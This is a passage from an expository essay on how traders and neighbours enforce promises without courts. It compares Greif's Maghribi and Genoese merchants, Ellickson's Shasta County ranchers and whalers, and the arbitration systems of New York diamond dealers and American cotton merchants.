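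The two samples are not fully comparable. The Maghribi sample consists of 119 traders in 175 letters, while the Genoese one consists of 190 families in a notary's register. Counting by family should make it easier to find both roles among the Genoese, which strengthens Greif's case. But the difference in documents weakens it, because letters mention unpaid favours, while two Genoese who exchanged favours had no reason to pay a notary to record them. This may explain some of the gap between 71 and 21 percent, but probably not all of it, since other historians also describe the Genoese agents of the period as men of modest means.

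A second side effect is that traders take an interest in each other's conduct. By Goldberg's count, about 15 percent of the content of the Geniza letters concerns the behaviour of other traders, more than any other subject except the reporting of transactions. In Greif's model, a merchant pays to stay in a network that shares news. If he drops out, the others no longer hear what happens to him, so an agent can rob him without losing his good name. The merchant would then have to pay an agent 18.5 dinars, the same as for a known cheat, so staying in touch is worth up to about 11 dinars a season to him. If merchants didn't punish agents on each other's behalf, they would have no reason to pay for information about an agent's past.

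Greif contrasts the Geniza letters with the archive of the Brignole, a Genoese merchant family. The historian Ricardo Court found that not one of the archive's thousands of letters gave details of a deal to anyone not involved in it. But these letters date from the sixteenth century, some 500 years later. For the twelfth century, Greif has to rely on historians' descriptions of the Genoese as secretive, and he concedes in his chapter that Genoa's records are not explicit about how merchants punished cheats. The 15 percent is therefore good evidence that Maghribi traders cared about each other's conduct, but weaker evidence that the Genoese of the time did not.

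The last comparison is how often Maghribi and Genoese merchants worked with outsiders. About 2 percent of the overseas agents in Greif's Maghribi sample were Muslim, although Jews and Muslims in this society often did business together. When Edwards and Ogilvie listed counterexamples, Greif checked their references and found six to ten Muslim agents and partners among at least 550 associates. In Genoa, people from elsewhere carried or received at least 18 percent of the money that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. From 1190 to 1192, 450 of the 1,363 people in Genoa's long-distance trade were foreigners or came from nearby towns.

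Under the coalition's rules, a member has to pay an outsider more than a fellow member to keep him honest. The outsider can't expect other members to hire him when the job ends, however well he behaves, so he has less to lose by cheating. He is like the known cheat in the earlier example, who needed 13.3 dinars rather than 7.6 to stay honest. He may need even more if he has other work to go back to, unless his own community would punish him for cheating a Maghribi. A Genoese merchant had no such reason to prefer his fellow citizens, so he could hire whoever knew the port best.

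These percentages measure different things, because the Maghribi figure covers people of another religion, while the Genoese figures cover people from another place, many of whom may have been fellow Christians from a few miles away. A fairer comparison would use the share of Maghribi agents who were Jews from outside the group. Greif maintains that such agents were also rare. He notes that the traders had no agency relations with Italian Jews, even though they thought trade with the Christian world was the most profitable. But he admits that it is sometimes hard to tell whether an Arabic-speaking Jewish trader was a Maghribi, which makes the share of outsiders difficult to establish.

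### Collectivist and individualist beliefs

The hiring model doesn't explain why two groups with the same ships and goods would have different expectations about whether merchants will hire a known cheat. In *Cultural Beliefs and the Organization of Society*, Greif (1994) attributes the difference to culture. He calls beliefs collectivist if people expect everyone in the group to respond to what one member does to another, and individualist if they don't.

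Greif argues that the Maghribis had absorbed the Muslim idea that each member of the community has a duty to correct the wrongs of others, and the Jewish idea that all Israel is responsible for one another. As migrants, they also kept up ties through which news travelled. The Genoese came from a Christian and feudal world that centred on the individual. He cites the spread of private confession in the twelfth century and the contract that founded the Genoese commune around 1096. Individuals made that contract with each other, even though clans dominated the city's politics.

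Genoa also grew fast. A few dozen Genoese merchants had once traded in each foreign port, but by the end of the twelfth century there were hundreds, and many newcomers were moving to Genoa. No one had a network that included all these families.

This last point seems more convincing than the religious ones. Gossip works better among migrants who know each other than in a fast-growing port, regardless of religious belief. Greif accepts that social and political events helped shape the outcome, and he mentions that Venice developed differently from Genoa despite sharing much of its heritage. Edwards and Ogilvie find no evidence that the Maghribis held more collectivist beliefs than European merchants did. Greif replies to those who explain everything by access to courts that the Genoese kept relying on bilateral reputation even when their courts were ineffective. That would rule out courts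 as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that religion or feudal custom caused the difference.

Greif argues that individualist beliefs led Genoa to rely on law. A Genoese agent who ran off with his principal's capital could set up as a merchant and hire agents on the same terms as the man he had robbed. To prevent this by wages alone, merchants would have had to pay agents all the profit and part of the capital, which would have made trade unsustainable. They therefore needed courts that could punish embezzlement. During the twelfth century the Genoese began registering contracts with notaries instead of making them by handshake, wrote down their commercial customs as law and set up permanent courts. Reputation still mattered where a court could not establish the facts, for instance when an agent overstated his expenses.

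Other Genoese institutions fit the same pattern. When the city declared an embargo, it prosecuted any merchant found in the forbidden port. In the thirteenth century its merchants adopted the family firm, a permanent partnership that outlived its founder and was less likely to go bankrupt, so its agents had less reason to fear losing their jobs through no fault of their own. In the earlier example, removing that risk entirely would save a merchant about 3 dinars a season if other merchants hired known cheats as readily as honest men, but only about half a dinar if they refused to hire cheats. The Maghribis therefore had less to gain from family firms, and Greif finds that they did not form them.

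The two groups also protected cargo differently. By the 1390s Genoese traders were using bills of lading, receipts from the ship's scribe that an agent could present to claim the goods. The Maghribis knew of them but hardly ever used them, and instead asked fellow members on board to watch the bales. When the covers of some bales tore on a voyage to Sicily in 1057, the ship's operator began stealing the contents. A trader wrote that his friends would have got nothing back if his brother had not been there to collect the goods.

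### Where the coalition stopped growing

In his chapter, Greif judges the coalition more efficient for trade inside the group, because it keeps agents honest at lower wages and needs no expensive courts. He does not claim it was the better system overall, because it also makes members pass up good business with outsiders. An agent born in a distant port may know the market better than any Maghribi who could move there, and still not be worth hiring, because the group cannot punish him if he cheats. When new markets opened, the Maghribis sent their own people to live there, so their trade could grow only as far as the group did. The emigrants' descendants went on trading with each other for generations.

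A Genoese merchant backed by a court could hire a stranger as his agent in such a port. Greif suggests that this mattered in the long run, because sustained growth probably requires a division of labour among strangers, which formal enforcement makes possible. He adds that the Genoese system may have led to better law because it worked badly without legal enforcement.

Greif is careful about how far the history supports this. The Maghribis seem to have been the more successful of the two at first, and in the eleventh century the Muslim Mediterranean had a more developed market economy than anywhere in Latin Europe. Italian merchants eventually drove Muslim traders out of the Mediterranean, but he finds no way to test from the records which system was more efficient. The Maghribis stopped trading in the late twelfth century for political reasons, then merged into the surrounding Jewish communities.

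## The view that norms need no organisation: the ranchers of Shasta County

A Maghribi merchant could punish a dishonest overseas agent by hiring someone else, but neighbouring landowners can't replace each other, because neither can move his land. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, studied how people in Shasta County, in northern California, dealt with the recurring problem of cattle straying onto a neighbour's property. He found that they kept order with almost no help from courts and without any organisation to write rules or judge disputes.

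### Coase's farmer and rancher

Ellickson went there to test a famous example in economics. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Suppose the cattle do $300 of damage a year and a fence would cost $200 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he builds the fence because it is cheaper. If the law doesn't, the farmer can offer him $250 to build it, and both come out $50 ahead. The fence goes up either way, and the law only determines who pays for it. According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing, changing who is liable does not change how people use their resources. Coase knew that real bargaining is costly, but some later scholars assumed the cost was trivial when only two people had to agree.

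In the example, both men know the law and bargain from it. Shasta County was a good place to check this because the law varied from one area to the next. In "closed range", a cattle owner is liable for damage his animals do on other people's land, even if he was careful. In "open range", which covers most of the countryside, he generally owes nothing for an accidental trespass, even if he was careless. But he must pay if the cattle broke through a fence that meets a legal standard, or if he sent them there on purpose. The county's elected Board of Supervisors can close the range in particular areas. It closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain in 1973, and refused to close 96 square miles nearby, around Oak Run, in 1982.

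Ellickson carried out 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: 11 cattle ranchers, four farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small plots that mostly belonged to retirees and newcomers from the cities. The others were with people such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He did not choose the landowners at random or use a standard questionnaire. He suspected that a few of them had retold events to make themselves look better, so he compared different people's accounts of the same incident and searched the court files.

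### One way of settling under two laws

Of 25 landowners, 21 knew whether their land was in open or closed range, but nobody Ellickson met had full working knowledge of the trespass rules. Landowners believed that the cattle owner always pays in closed range and never pays in open range. Two of the most sophisticated open-range ranchers did not know that a proper fence entitled a farmer to damages. The legal specialists did worse on closed range, where they thought a cattle owner had to pay only if he was negligent.

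These mistakes hardly mattered, because neighbours did not use the law to settle trespasses. Ellickson found no case in which the type of range had affected the outcome. One rancher, Kevin O'Hara (all names are pseudonyms), insisted on paying a neighbour for a ruined corn crop because he "felt responsible", and said he would have felt the same under either rule.

Coase's prediction therefore held up in one respect, since the liability rule did not affect the quality of fences, but his explanation did not. In his example, people bargain around the law because bargaining takes little effort or money, whereas people in Shasta County ignored the law because learning and enforcing it took too much of both for such small losses.

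Another, simpler explanation for the similar fences is that ranchers build them mainly to protect their own cattle from rustlers, poisonous plants and other people's bulls. Fenced pasture rented for about $10 a month for each cow and calf, compared with about $3 for unfenced pasture. A rancher who would put up a fence anyway has little reason to care which rule applies, so the fences are weak evidence that norms replaced law. People's behaviour after cattle got through a fence is better evidence.

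### Phone calls, favours and debts

Most cattlemen thought an owner was responsible for his animals wherever they strayed. A neighbour who found a stray would phone the owner, who was expected to collect it promptly, apologise and thank the caller. If collecting it was inconvenient, the animal might stay until the next round-up, eating feed worth perhaps $10 to $100. The largest ranchers Ellickson interviewed in the area had never charged anyone for such feed or been asked to pay for it.

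Losses like these were easy to tolerate. Deer jumped the fences and ate the grass anyway, and most people expected their own animals to stray sometimes. If one neighbour's cattle caused more than their share of damage, the other kept a rough mental account. The two also dealt with each other over water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, so a favour in one area could cancel a debt in another. People preferred to settle in kind. If your goat ate a neighbour's tomatoes, you would help replant them, because paying money would be "too cold and too impersonal".

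Being owed something could also be useful. Larry Brennan lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to cattle belonging to Frank Ellis, who ran a herd of two to three thousand across other people's land. Ellis offered him hay from his own barn, but Brennan refused, partly because he had left the bales unfenced and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt. This is close to bilateral reputation. It depends on the debtor wanting to stay on good terms, and Ellis left the county in May 1982.

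### From gossip to a lawsuit

If a polite phone call did not work, Ellickson found that people had four kinds of response, which he lists from mildest to most serious:

1. Self-help, which starts with gossip. A victim might then drive the cattle somewhere inconvenient for their owner, threaten to kill them, or actually harm them.
2. A complaint to a county official.
3. A claim for money, made without a lawyer.
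4. A formal legal claim.

Gossip was usually enough, especially against families who had lived there for generations and planned to stay. One resident told others that a rancher had been rude when collecting his strays, and got an apology.

Ellickson considers fear of physical retaliation one of the main reasons for order in the county. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal. Killing one is a crime in California, but Ellickson learned of two people who had shot cattle. Another rancher said he had castrated a neighbour's bull after a law enforcement official promised to have "deaf ears". Victims mostly retaliate on their own, so gossip is the main form of community enforcement.

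In most years nobody in the county sued over trespassing livestock. Ellickson found only two trespass victims in his study area who had gone to a lawyer. One was Doug Heinz, a ranchette owner who seized three of Ellis's cattle after they broke through his fence, fed them for three months and sued for $750. Ellis countersued, demanding $11,500 for two cows he accused Heinz of shooting. They settled, and Ellis's insurer paid Heinz $400. Other residents tended to call the people in both disputes "bad apples" or "odd ducks".

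### Where the ranchers turned to law and politics

Ellis was the hardest test of the norms, and they failed to control him. At least eight ranchette owners built fences at their own expense to keep his cattle out. Some reported him to the board of the Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would care what other large ranchers thought, but he didn't. Ellis had lived in the county for about nine years, but the association's president later explained that informal pressure would not work on him because he hadn't been there "all that long".

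John Caton, the local member of the Board of Supervisors, had more success. He threatened to support closing the range at Oak Run unless Ellis fenced three miles of a dangerous road. Ellis eventually built the fence, which cost up to $10,000, but had it torn down when he left. By then he had run out of money and his banks were seizing his cattle, so creditors with legal claims stopped him after his neighbours had failed to.

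The 1973 closure at Round Mountain also came after neighbourly pressure had failed. Mountain cattle got into John Woodbury's alfalfa field more than a dozen times that summer, and he phoned Caton to complain each time. After the closure, many ranchers gave up their grazing leases in the mountains, and by the early 1980s cattle trespassed on Woodbury's land only a couple of times a year.

The ranchers seem to have acted on a mistaken belief about the law. They thought that a driver who hits a cow in open range has to pay for it ("the motorist buys the cow"), while in closed range the rancher pays. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous review of Ellickson's book *Order Without Law* (1991), recounts his finding that the type of range made little or no difference in these cases. Ranchers who went to court over collisions settled or lost. One couple without enough insurance lost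 $100,000 after a motorist hit three of their cattle in open range.

Even if the ranchers had been right, the extra insurance would have cost only about $10 a year. Ellickson argues that they fought closures so hard because open range symbolised their standing in a county that was filling up with newcomers. This is plausible but hard to test, since on his account the ranchers would not admit to it.

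The law had no visible effect on how neighbours settled a trespass, but it did affect how many cattle were roaming. Ranchers also used it against strangers. In *Beastly Neighbors*, a 1993 review of the book, Yngvesson points to two brothers who filed numerous small claims against motorists for killing their livestock.

### The hypothesis about close-knit groups

Ellickson went on to propose a general theory. In the version Astral Codex Ten quotes, members of a close-knit group develop norms that maximise the total welfare they get from their "workaday affairs" with one another. A group is close-knit if power is widely spread among its members and news about conduct circulates easily, so that each member can find out who has behaved badly and do something about it.

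The theory takes basic rules for granted, such as those against murder and theft, and does not cover charity. "Welfare" means what something is worth to an ordinary member, so a man unusually upset by stray cows gets no special treatment. The theory also counts only the welfare of members, and a norm that is good for them may be bad for everyone else.

On this theory, ranchers are responsible for their cattle because they can prevent the damage more cheaply than their neighbours can. Ellickson predicts that in the mid-nineteenth century the norm instead made farmers responsible for protecting their fields. Farms were rare, cattle roamed everywhere and barbed wire did not yet exist, so it would have been cheaper for farmers to fence their fields than for ranchers to fence in their cattle.

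In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) applied the theory to whalers, who had far more at stake. In the nineteenth century a single whale could be worth more than $2,000, while an average American family earned $600 to $800 a year. Crews often disputed who owned a whale that one had harpooned and another had killed. Off Greenland, where the whales were slow, a crew owned a whale as long as their line held it. Sperm whales were stronger and often broke free, so whalers who hunted them tended to give the whale to whichever crew harpooned it first, provided that crew kept up the chase. Both rules rewarded the hardest part of the hunt and let others take whales that had been lost. Whalers never let a ship pull away a whale that another had caught, a practice that would have encouraged crews to wait and steal.

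American whalers went more than a century without a reported court case over who owned a whale. The reported cases date from the 1850s onwards, when the industry was starting to decline. Ellickson suggests that whalers who expected to leave the trade soon had less reason to cooperate, as the models of reputation predict.

He concedes that explanations made after the fact can be "too pat", and later work gives some reason for doubt. *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (Deal 2011) argues that a court misread whaling practice in the North Pacific and that legal scholars accepted its account. Deal finds that whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk, where the American cases arose, settled disputes one at a time, without a universal rule. If so, whalers still kept order without courts, but there is less evidence that they did so by adopting efficient rules. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of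 Property* reports a laboratory experiment in which two kinds of prey were not enough to produce two different rules of capture.

### How much ranchers can teach us about traders

A rancher whose field has been trespassed on has better information than the merchant in Fustat had. He can see the stray cow and its owner's brand, while the merchant could not see what his goods had sold for. The rancher also holds the offender's property, whereas in trade the agent usually holds the merchant's goods.

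The stakes were small too. Yngvesson suggests that people may have put up with losses because they were too small to justify a lawsuit, rather than because of a norm of neighbourliness. This can't be the whole explanation, because ranchers rarely made even informal claims, which cost almost nothing. An adjuster at the company that insured most of them could not remember a single rancher's claim for trespass damage in 20 years. But Ellickson reports that people with unusually large losses were more likely to ask for money. An overseas agent who could steal several years' earnings would be much harder to control through norms alone.

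Yngvesson also doubts that the county was close-knit. Ranchers had long-standing ties to local officials and ranchette owners mostly did not, so power was not widely spread. Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, describes the theory as applying to well-informed and "similarly endowed" people, meaning those with similar resources, whose cooperation does not harm outsiders. The ranchette owners' appeals to officials are consistent with that version, but they make Shasta County a less convincing example of it.

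Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, objects that the law was present throughout, because it defined who owned the land and the cattle. Ellickson can accept this, since his theory assumes such ground rules, and ranchers did report rustlers to the authorities. But it means his study can't show how people would keep order if nobody enforced property rights.

Whalers' norms, for example, may have harmed outsiders. The rules helped crews catch whales efficiently, and whalers depleted one hunting ground after another. Ellickson thinks diffuse norms were poorly suited to setting quotas, which would have required scientific knowledge and worldwide monitoring. He thinks a trade association or a legal system would probably have done better. He adds that New Englanders may have profited from killing whales quickly if they expected rivals to take any they left.

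Ellickson also says little about how a group arrives at good norms. The economist Bryan Caplan says the book's only weakness is that it does not explain how efficient norms outcompete inefficient ones. Astral Codex Ten adds that Ellickson does not say how fast norms improve, which makes it easy to excuse a bad norm as one that is still changing. In Greif's hiring model, for example, merchants could end up either refusing known cheats or hiring them. Ellickson's hypothesis predicts that a close-knit group will settle on whichever makes its members better off, but it does not explain how.

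## The view that reputation needs an organisation: diamond and cotton merchants

Scholars who think gossip needs an organisation behind it rely heavily on the diamond and cotton trades. Stray cattle in Shasta County rarely cost anyone more than a few hundred dollars, but a diamond dealer may hand over stones worth a hundred times as much to a buyer who will pay in two months and could easily carry them out of the country. Diamond dealers have also kept most of their promises without going to court, but through a club with written rules, elected judges and a noticeboard that names people who don't pay. Cotton merchants built a similar organisation.

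### Small stones and long credit

A dealer who runs off with diamonds he hasn't paid for can easily hide them and sell them almost anywhere. Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, argues that courts are therefore useless against him. One dealer said that if a man doesn't want to pay, "there's no real way to get it from him".

Dealers can avoid the risk by exchanging cash for stones on the spot, and they often do for small trades, but most can't afford to do it every time. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes the trade around 1990, when the De Beers cartel controlled at least 80 percent of the world's rough (uncut) diamonds. De Beers sold them in London ten times a year and wanted full payment within seven days. Its customers needed three or four months to sort, cut, polish and sell what they had bought, and 30 to 40 percent of polished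 sales came in November and December. Dealers therefore gave each other 30 or 60 days to pay, which is roughly how long it takes to cut a stone.

Brokers are an even greater risk, because they carry stones they don't own and may earn a commission of only 1 percent. At that rate, a broker who sells a $100,000 parcel earns $1,000, so he would have to sell a hundred such parcels to earn what one is worth.

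Buyers take risks as well. Lasers and chemicals can disguise a flaw or improve a stone's colour, and laboratory tests cost too much to use on every purchase.

Even when the debtor stays in town, a lawsuit is a poor remedy. A case in New York could take up to three years. The court would add interest to the debt, but interest compensates a seller only if he can borrow in the meantime, and many dealers can't. They may have to stop trading until they are paid. Courts seldom award the profits lost as a result, because nobody can estimate them with confidence.

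### Joining the Diamond Dealers Club

The New York Diamond Dealers Club is a bourse, a members' exchange where dealers meet to trade under common rules. Around 1990 it had 2,000 members, who handled about 80 percent of the rough diamonds entering the United States.

To join, a dealer needed at least two years in the trade and had to answer any questions the board asked. The club displayed his photograph for ten days so that members could object. If he got in, he paid $5,000 plus $1,000 a year and spent two years on probation, when the board could remove him for any reason. He also signed an agreement to bring every diamond dispute with another member to the club. If he went to court instead, the club could fine or expel him, and the court would refuse to hear the case.

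Dealers from out of town could enter the trading hall only if a member introduced them and took "full financial responsibility" for any debts they incurred there. The member earned 1 percent of each deal but could end up owing the full price, so he had good reason to be careful about whom he introduced.

Members closed a deal with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, "luck and blessing", and the club's rules made these spoken agreements binding. They put more in writing when a handshake alone could be abused. A buyer could make an offer by having the stone sealed in an envelope, with his terms on the outside and his signature across the seal. The offer then bound him until one o'clock the next day. If he changed his mind and hid from the seller, the seller could write his acceptance on the envelope and have a director of the club certify the time.

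The envelope also kept brokers honest by letting the seller read the buyer's price for himself. Without it, a broker with an offer of $500 a carat could tell the seller it was $400 and keep the difference. The merchant in Fustat feared the same lie from his agent in Palermo. Bernstein thinks reputation alone is a poor safeguard against such lies because they are so hard to detect.

### One dispute, from complaint to noticeboard

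Suppose a member buys a stone for $40,000 on sixty-day terms, then refuses to pay because he has discovered that it was treated to hide a flaw. The seller, who says he didn't know about the treatment, files a written complaint with the club and pays a small fee.

The club's Floor Committee checks whether the two men disagree about a fact that matters. If the buyer had no excuse for not paying, the committee could bar him from the trading hall for up to 20 days and fine him up to $1,000. Here they disagree about what the seller knew, so the committee sends the case on.

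Both men must then meet a panel of three conciliators, who try to get them to settle. The club received about 150 disputes a year, and Bernstein estimates that 80 to 85 percent ended at this stage.

If the two still can't agree, the case goes to arbitrators, whom the members elect from among themselves for two-year terms. The arbitrators hold the hearing even if one side stays away, and they must decide within ten days of the hearing. In a case like this, they ask whether the seller knew, or should have known, about the treatment. The reputation of the person who sold him the stone is important evidence.

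If the arbitrators order the buyer to pay, he has ten days to appeal to five others who did not hear the case. An appeal costs three times the original fee, and he must deposit cash or security for the whole award, so he can't use the appeal to hold on to the money.

If the buyer hasn't paid within ten working days, the club posts the decision and his photograph in its rooms. It also informs every other bourse in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, which had 20 members at the time, so his picture might also go up in Antwerp or Tel Aviv. A member of any of these bourses could trade at all the others, and each bourse had agreed to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allowed.

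The club could also suspend or expel him. It preferred suspension, because an expelled member has little left to lose and may sue. Bankruptcy law cancels debts that a person cannot pay, but the club suspended members who went bankrupt and readmitted them only if they arranged to repay their creditors in full.

### What the arbitrators could do that a judge could not

The club's arbitrators could award whatever they thought right, add a penalty, or order a gift to charity, whereas a judge has to limit damages to the loss the injured side can prove. In one case a dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it. He apologised, but the story had already spread through the club. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

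They could also rely on their own knowledge of the trade and hear evidence that a court would exclude, but they were not much better than judges at estimating lost profits. Their main advantage was speed, because a seller who gets his money quickly loses less business.

The arbitrators' decisions could be hard to predict. In unusual cases they drew on trade custom, common sense, some Jewish law and, last of all, the law of the land. Dealers complained that the arbitrators tended to split the difference, and many settled rather than risk an unpredictable ruling.

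### Why the club kept its cases secret

If the buyer paid on time, the club kept both the award and the existence of the case secret. Secrecy protects a dealer until the case is over, because others charge him more for credit, or refuse it, when they hear he is in a dispute, even if he turns out to be in the right. It also gives the loser a strong reason to pay promptly, because paying keeps his name off the wall.

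Publishing every award could also mislead people. A dealer who paid a large sum after an honest misunderstanding would look worse than one who paid a small sum for theft. To prevent this, the arbitrators would have to publish the facts as well, and members would then want formal rules of evidence, which would slow arbitration down. Bernstein suggests that traders most need to know whether a dealer settles his disputes or obeys the ruling. The private judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model likewise records only unpaid judgments.

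But secrecy made it harder for members to learn the rules. One dealer sold a treated stone without disclosing the treatment, which few people had heard of at the time. The arbitrators cancelled the sale but fined him very little, since a careful dealer would not have known to ask about it. By the end of the case the treatment was well known, and the arbitrators intended to fine the next offender heavily. One of them wanted to write an opinion explaining this, but the club published no reasons, so members who heard the result through gossip might have concluded that hiding the treatment was a minor offence.

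### The courts behind the club

The club still relied partly on the state. New York's courts enforced members' agreement to arbitrate and would turn an unpaid award into a court judgment. The club's rules then made the loser pay another 15 percent towards the winner's legal costs. Courts also checked whether the club had followed fair procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. In 1984 a court took a case away from the club and sent it to an independent arbitrator, after a letter circulated at the club accusing one party of sympathy for the Palestine Liberation Organization.

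Dealers relied on the law more when outsiders were involved. Banks wanted loan agreements they could enforce. Some dealers also began to draw up formal papers when they left stones with another dealer to sell. Without these papers, courts would treat the stones as the other dealer's if he went bankrupt and share them among his creditors.

Winners rarely asked a court to confirm an award, and dealers outside the club rarely sued each other. Bernstein concludes that diamond dealers keep their promises mainly because they fear for their reputations. This evidence has the same weakness as Macaulay's, since a dealer with a shop and a bank account in New York knew that the winner could ask a court to enforce the award, with 15 percent added.

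The threats of the court and the club are both much weaker against someone who is ready to disappear with the stones. Richman points out that a fine or an expulsion doesn't deter a person who never intends to trade again. He thinks the club's only role is to spread information, and that something else must make people care what it announces.

### Heirs and neighbours

Richman tries to explain why Jewish merchants dominate the diamond trade. In the mid-2000s they made up 85 to 90 percent of the New York club's members. He accepts that history played a part, since European rulers kept Jews out of many occupations and often expelled them, which made portable goods attractive. But he thinks they stayed ahead because other dealers could trust them with stones they had not yet paid for. Dealers and brokers are trusted for different reasons.

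Most dealers belong to family firms. A dealer making his last trade has no future business of his own to lose, but his relatives do. Young dealers rely on the family's reputation when they start out, and an older relative promises to cover any losses they cause.

Suppose an old dealer has two children who will each earn $10,000 a season as long as the family's name is good. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, their future earnings are worth $180,000 today. If he cares about their income as much as his own, he has twice as much to lose on his last day as a childless dealer who earns $10,000 a season and expects to trade forever.

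This does not work for most of the brokers and cutters. Many are ultra-Orthodox Jews in strict, closed religious communities, and they generally have no firm to pass on. They would rather their sons spent their lives studying religious texts, and hope to stop work and do the same. Richman calls them "diamond-studded paupers". They dress in worn clothes and handle other people's stones worth fortunes, often with no record except the owner's name on an envelope.

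Jewish diamond merchants who break their promises can lose their place in the community. Religious leaders can withhold an honour in the synagogue, a role in daily prayers or a place at a sought-after school. Parents with a bad name struggle to arrange good marriages for their children. A rabbinical court can order a payment to charity or, very rarely, expel someone from the community.

A broker who runs off with a parcel of diamonds loses all of this, so his exit cost (what a member loses by leaving a group or being expelled from it) is very high. Men usually study full-time for several years after they marry, so by the time they handle diamonds they also have a wife and children in the community, which raises the exit cost further.

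Richman expresses this in a model that economists use for religious groups. In this model, a person's welfare depends on ordinary goods, on religious goods available only inside the community, and on how much the other members take part. Welfare falls to zero if any of the three is missing, so no quantity of stolen diamonds can make up for exile. This assumption guarantees the conclusion, but it is too strong, because Richman reports that members occasionally leave. The argument still works under the weaker assumption that most brokers would lose more from exile than they would gain by stealing a parcel of diamonds.

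The evidence from other countries is more persuasive. Nearly all of India's leading diamond merchants are Jains, a religious minority, from the small town of Palanpur, and they work in family firms. By the mid-2000s, Indian traders, nearly all of them Palanpuri Jains, handled about two thirds of Antwerp's diamond trade. Indian couriers called angadias, all from one community in Gujarat, carry the stones between Mumbai and the cutting workshops. A group of thirty unarmed couriers typically carried $4 million worth a day by third-class rail, on salaries of less than $50 a month.

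So Jewish law and history can't be essential, but a close community or a family firm may be. Israel is a partial exception, because in its early years refugees with no family in the trade learned to cut diamonds and then opened their own workshops. Richman suggests that they had little chance of fleeing and that a strong national spirit held them together, which is possible but looks like an explanation made to fit. He also doesn't compare how often dealers with and without family or community ties default, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

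### Cotton merchants and their private legal system

Cotton is a better test than diamonds of what an organisation can do, because no single ethnic or religious group ran the trade. American cotton merchants and textile mills have used their own rules since the mid-nineteenth century. Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, calls this a private legal system, in which the industry writes its own contract law, runs its own tribunals and enforces their rulings with its own penalties.

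Merchants took their disputes with each other to one of four regional shippers' associations or to the Memphis Cotton Exchange, whose 90 member firms typically handled about three quarters of the American cotton trade. Disputes between merchants and mills went to a Board of Appeals, which the two sides' trade associations jointly ran.

The written rules left little room for argument. American commercial law repeatedly relies on what is "reasonable", but that word appeared only once in the Southern Mill Rules, which covered most sales to mills. A mill that received underweight cotton, for instance, had seven business days to claim. Anyone who broke a contract owed the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus half a cent a pound. The injured side established the market price by collecting three genuine offers.

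Suppose a merchant signs a forward contract to sell a mill 100,000 pounds of cotton on a later date at a fixed price of 70 cents a pound. By then the market price has risen to 90 cents. He could make an extra $20,000 by selling the cotton to someone else, but he would then owe the mill $20,500.

The mill can use that money to buy other cotton, but it gets nothing for the days its looms stood idle. In a 1996 case a buyer claimed $158,500 for knock-on losses, and the Board of Appeals awarded nothing. To prove such losses, a mill would have to reveal its costs, profits and customers, which the merchant could use against it in their next negotiation. Many firms care more about keeping this information private than about full compensation. Bernstein accepts that the damages are too low to prevent enough breaches by themselves, and she thinks reputation has to deter the rest.

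People from the trade decided the cases quickly. In Memphis, seven arbitrators held a hearing, and from 1978 to 1991 the average case took 39 days from filing to decision. The Board of Appeals usually had two arbitrators, one from each side of the trade, who worked from documents with the parties' names blacked out. It sent its written opinions, also without names, to every member of both associations, so members could check whether it was favouring merchants or mills.

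Cotton arbitrators followed the written rules much more closely than diamond arbitrators did. A Memphis panel in 1985 even wrote that the penalty it was imposing was unjust. Bernstein argues that this strictness makes it safer for people to do each other favours. For example, a truck might reach a mill an hour after closing on a Friday, while a manager who could unload it happens to be there. A court might treat repeated favours like this as part of the contract, so a cautious manager would refuse. Under the cotton rules, he can unload the truck without being obliged to do it again.

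A merchant who ignored a ruling could lose his membership, and the associations publicised this. Three of the four regional associations could also expel a member for defying another association's ruling. Of the 13 mills Bernstein asked, twelve would buy from a merchant who didn't belong to an association. When she asked about a merchant whom an association had expelled, six said they wouldn't buy from him, three said they probably wouldn't, and none gave an unqualified yes. The sample is small, but it suggests that mills cared more about an association's judgment against a merchant than about whether he was a member.

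The mills' association did not expel anyone. But there were few mills, so news spread quickly when one did not pay an award. Merchants then charged that mill more, demanded cash in advance or refused to sell to it. Bankers also passed on news. Three banks financed most merchants and asked about a borrower's reputation before lending.

The associations also worked to keep their members socially close. Most Memphis merchants once had offices on the same street, and a man who broke his word lost friends as well as customers. As those ties weakened, the associations and the exchange put on family conventions, golf and domino tournaments, a debutante ball and a yearly Cotton Carnival. By 1979 there were more than 80 clubs for cotton men's wives. People had built this social circle on purpose, but it was not open to everybody, and critics accused the carnival of class and racial elitism.

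### What an organisation adds to gossip

Cotton merchants gossiped as much as ranchers did. One merchant said that Memphis's main cotton street was "worse than a bunch of old women". But gossip is unreliable when the facts are unclear, as they often are in cotton. Two honest experts can grade the same bale differently, and a bale can be damaged on the way to the mill.

Suppose a mill complains that a merchant has sent poor cotton. The merchant knows she shipped good cotton but can't tell whether the mill is lying. If she retaliates and the mill then does the same, they may ruin a relationship they both value. The traders in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model face the same problem whenever a deal fails.

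The cotton associations set up a separate tribunal that decides only questions of quality, and nobody has to allege a breach to use it. If it finds that the cotton was poor, the merchant learns that the complaint was fair and can replace the bales. The arrangement was not entirely private, because from 1972 graders at the US Department of Agriculture did the testing.

People also need to agree on what counts as bad behaviour. Bernstein notes that a sixty-year-old diamond dealer may be appalled by something a thirty-year-old considers normal. An Israeli dealer told her that his bourse contained small groups, each with its own standard of fair trading. Gossip that a man is "unethical" means little if the listener doesn't know whose standard he broke. The cotton associations dealt with this by circulating rule changes and arbitrators' opinions, and newcomers could study the main rules at an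 eight-week summer school.

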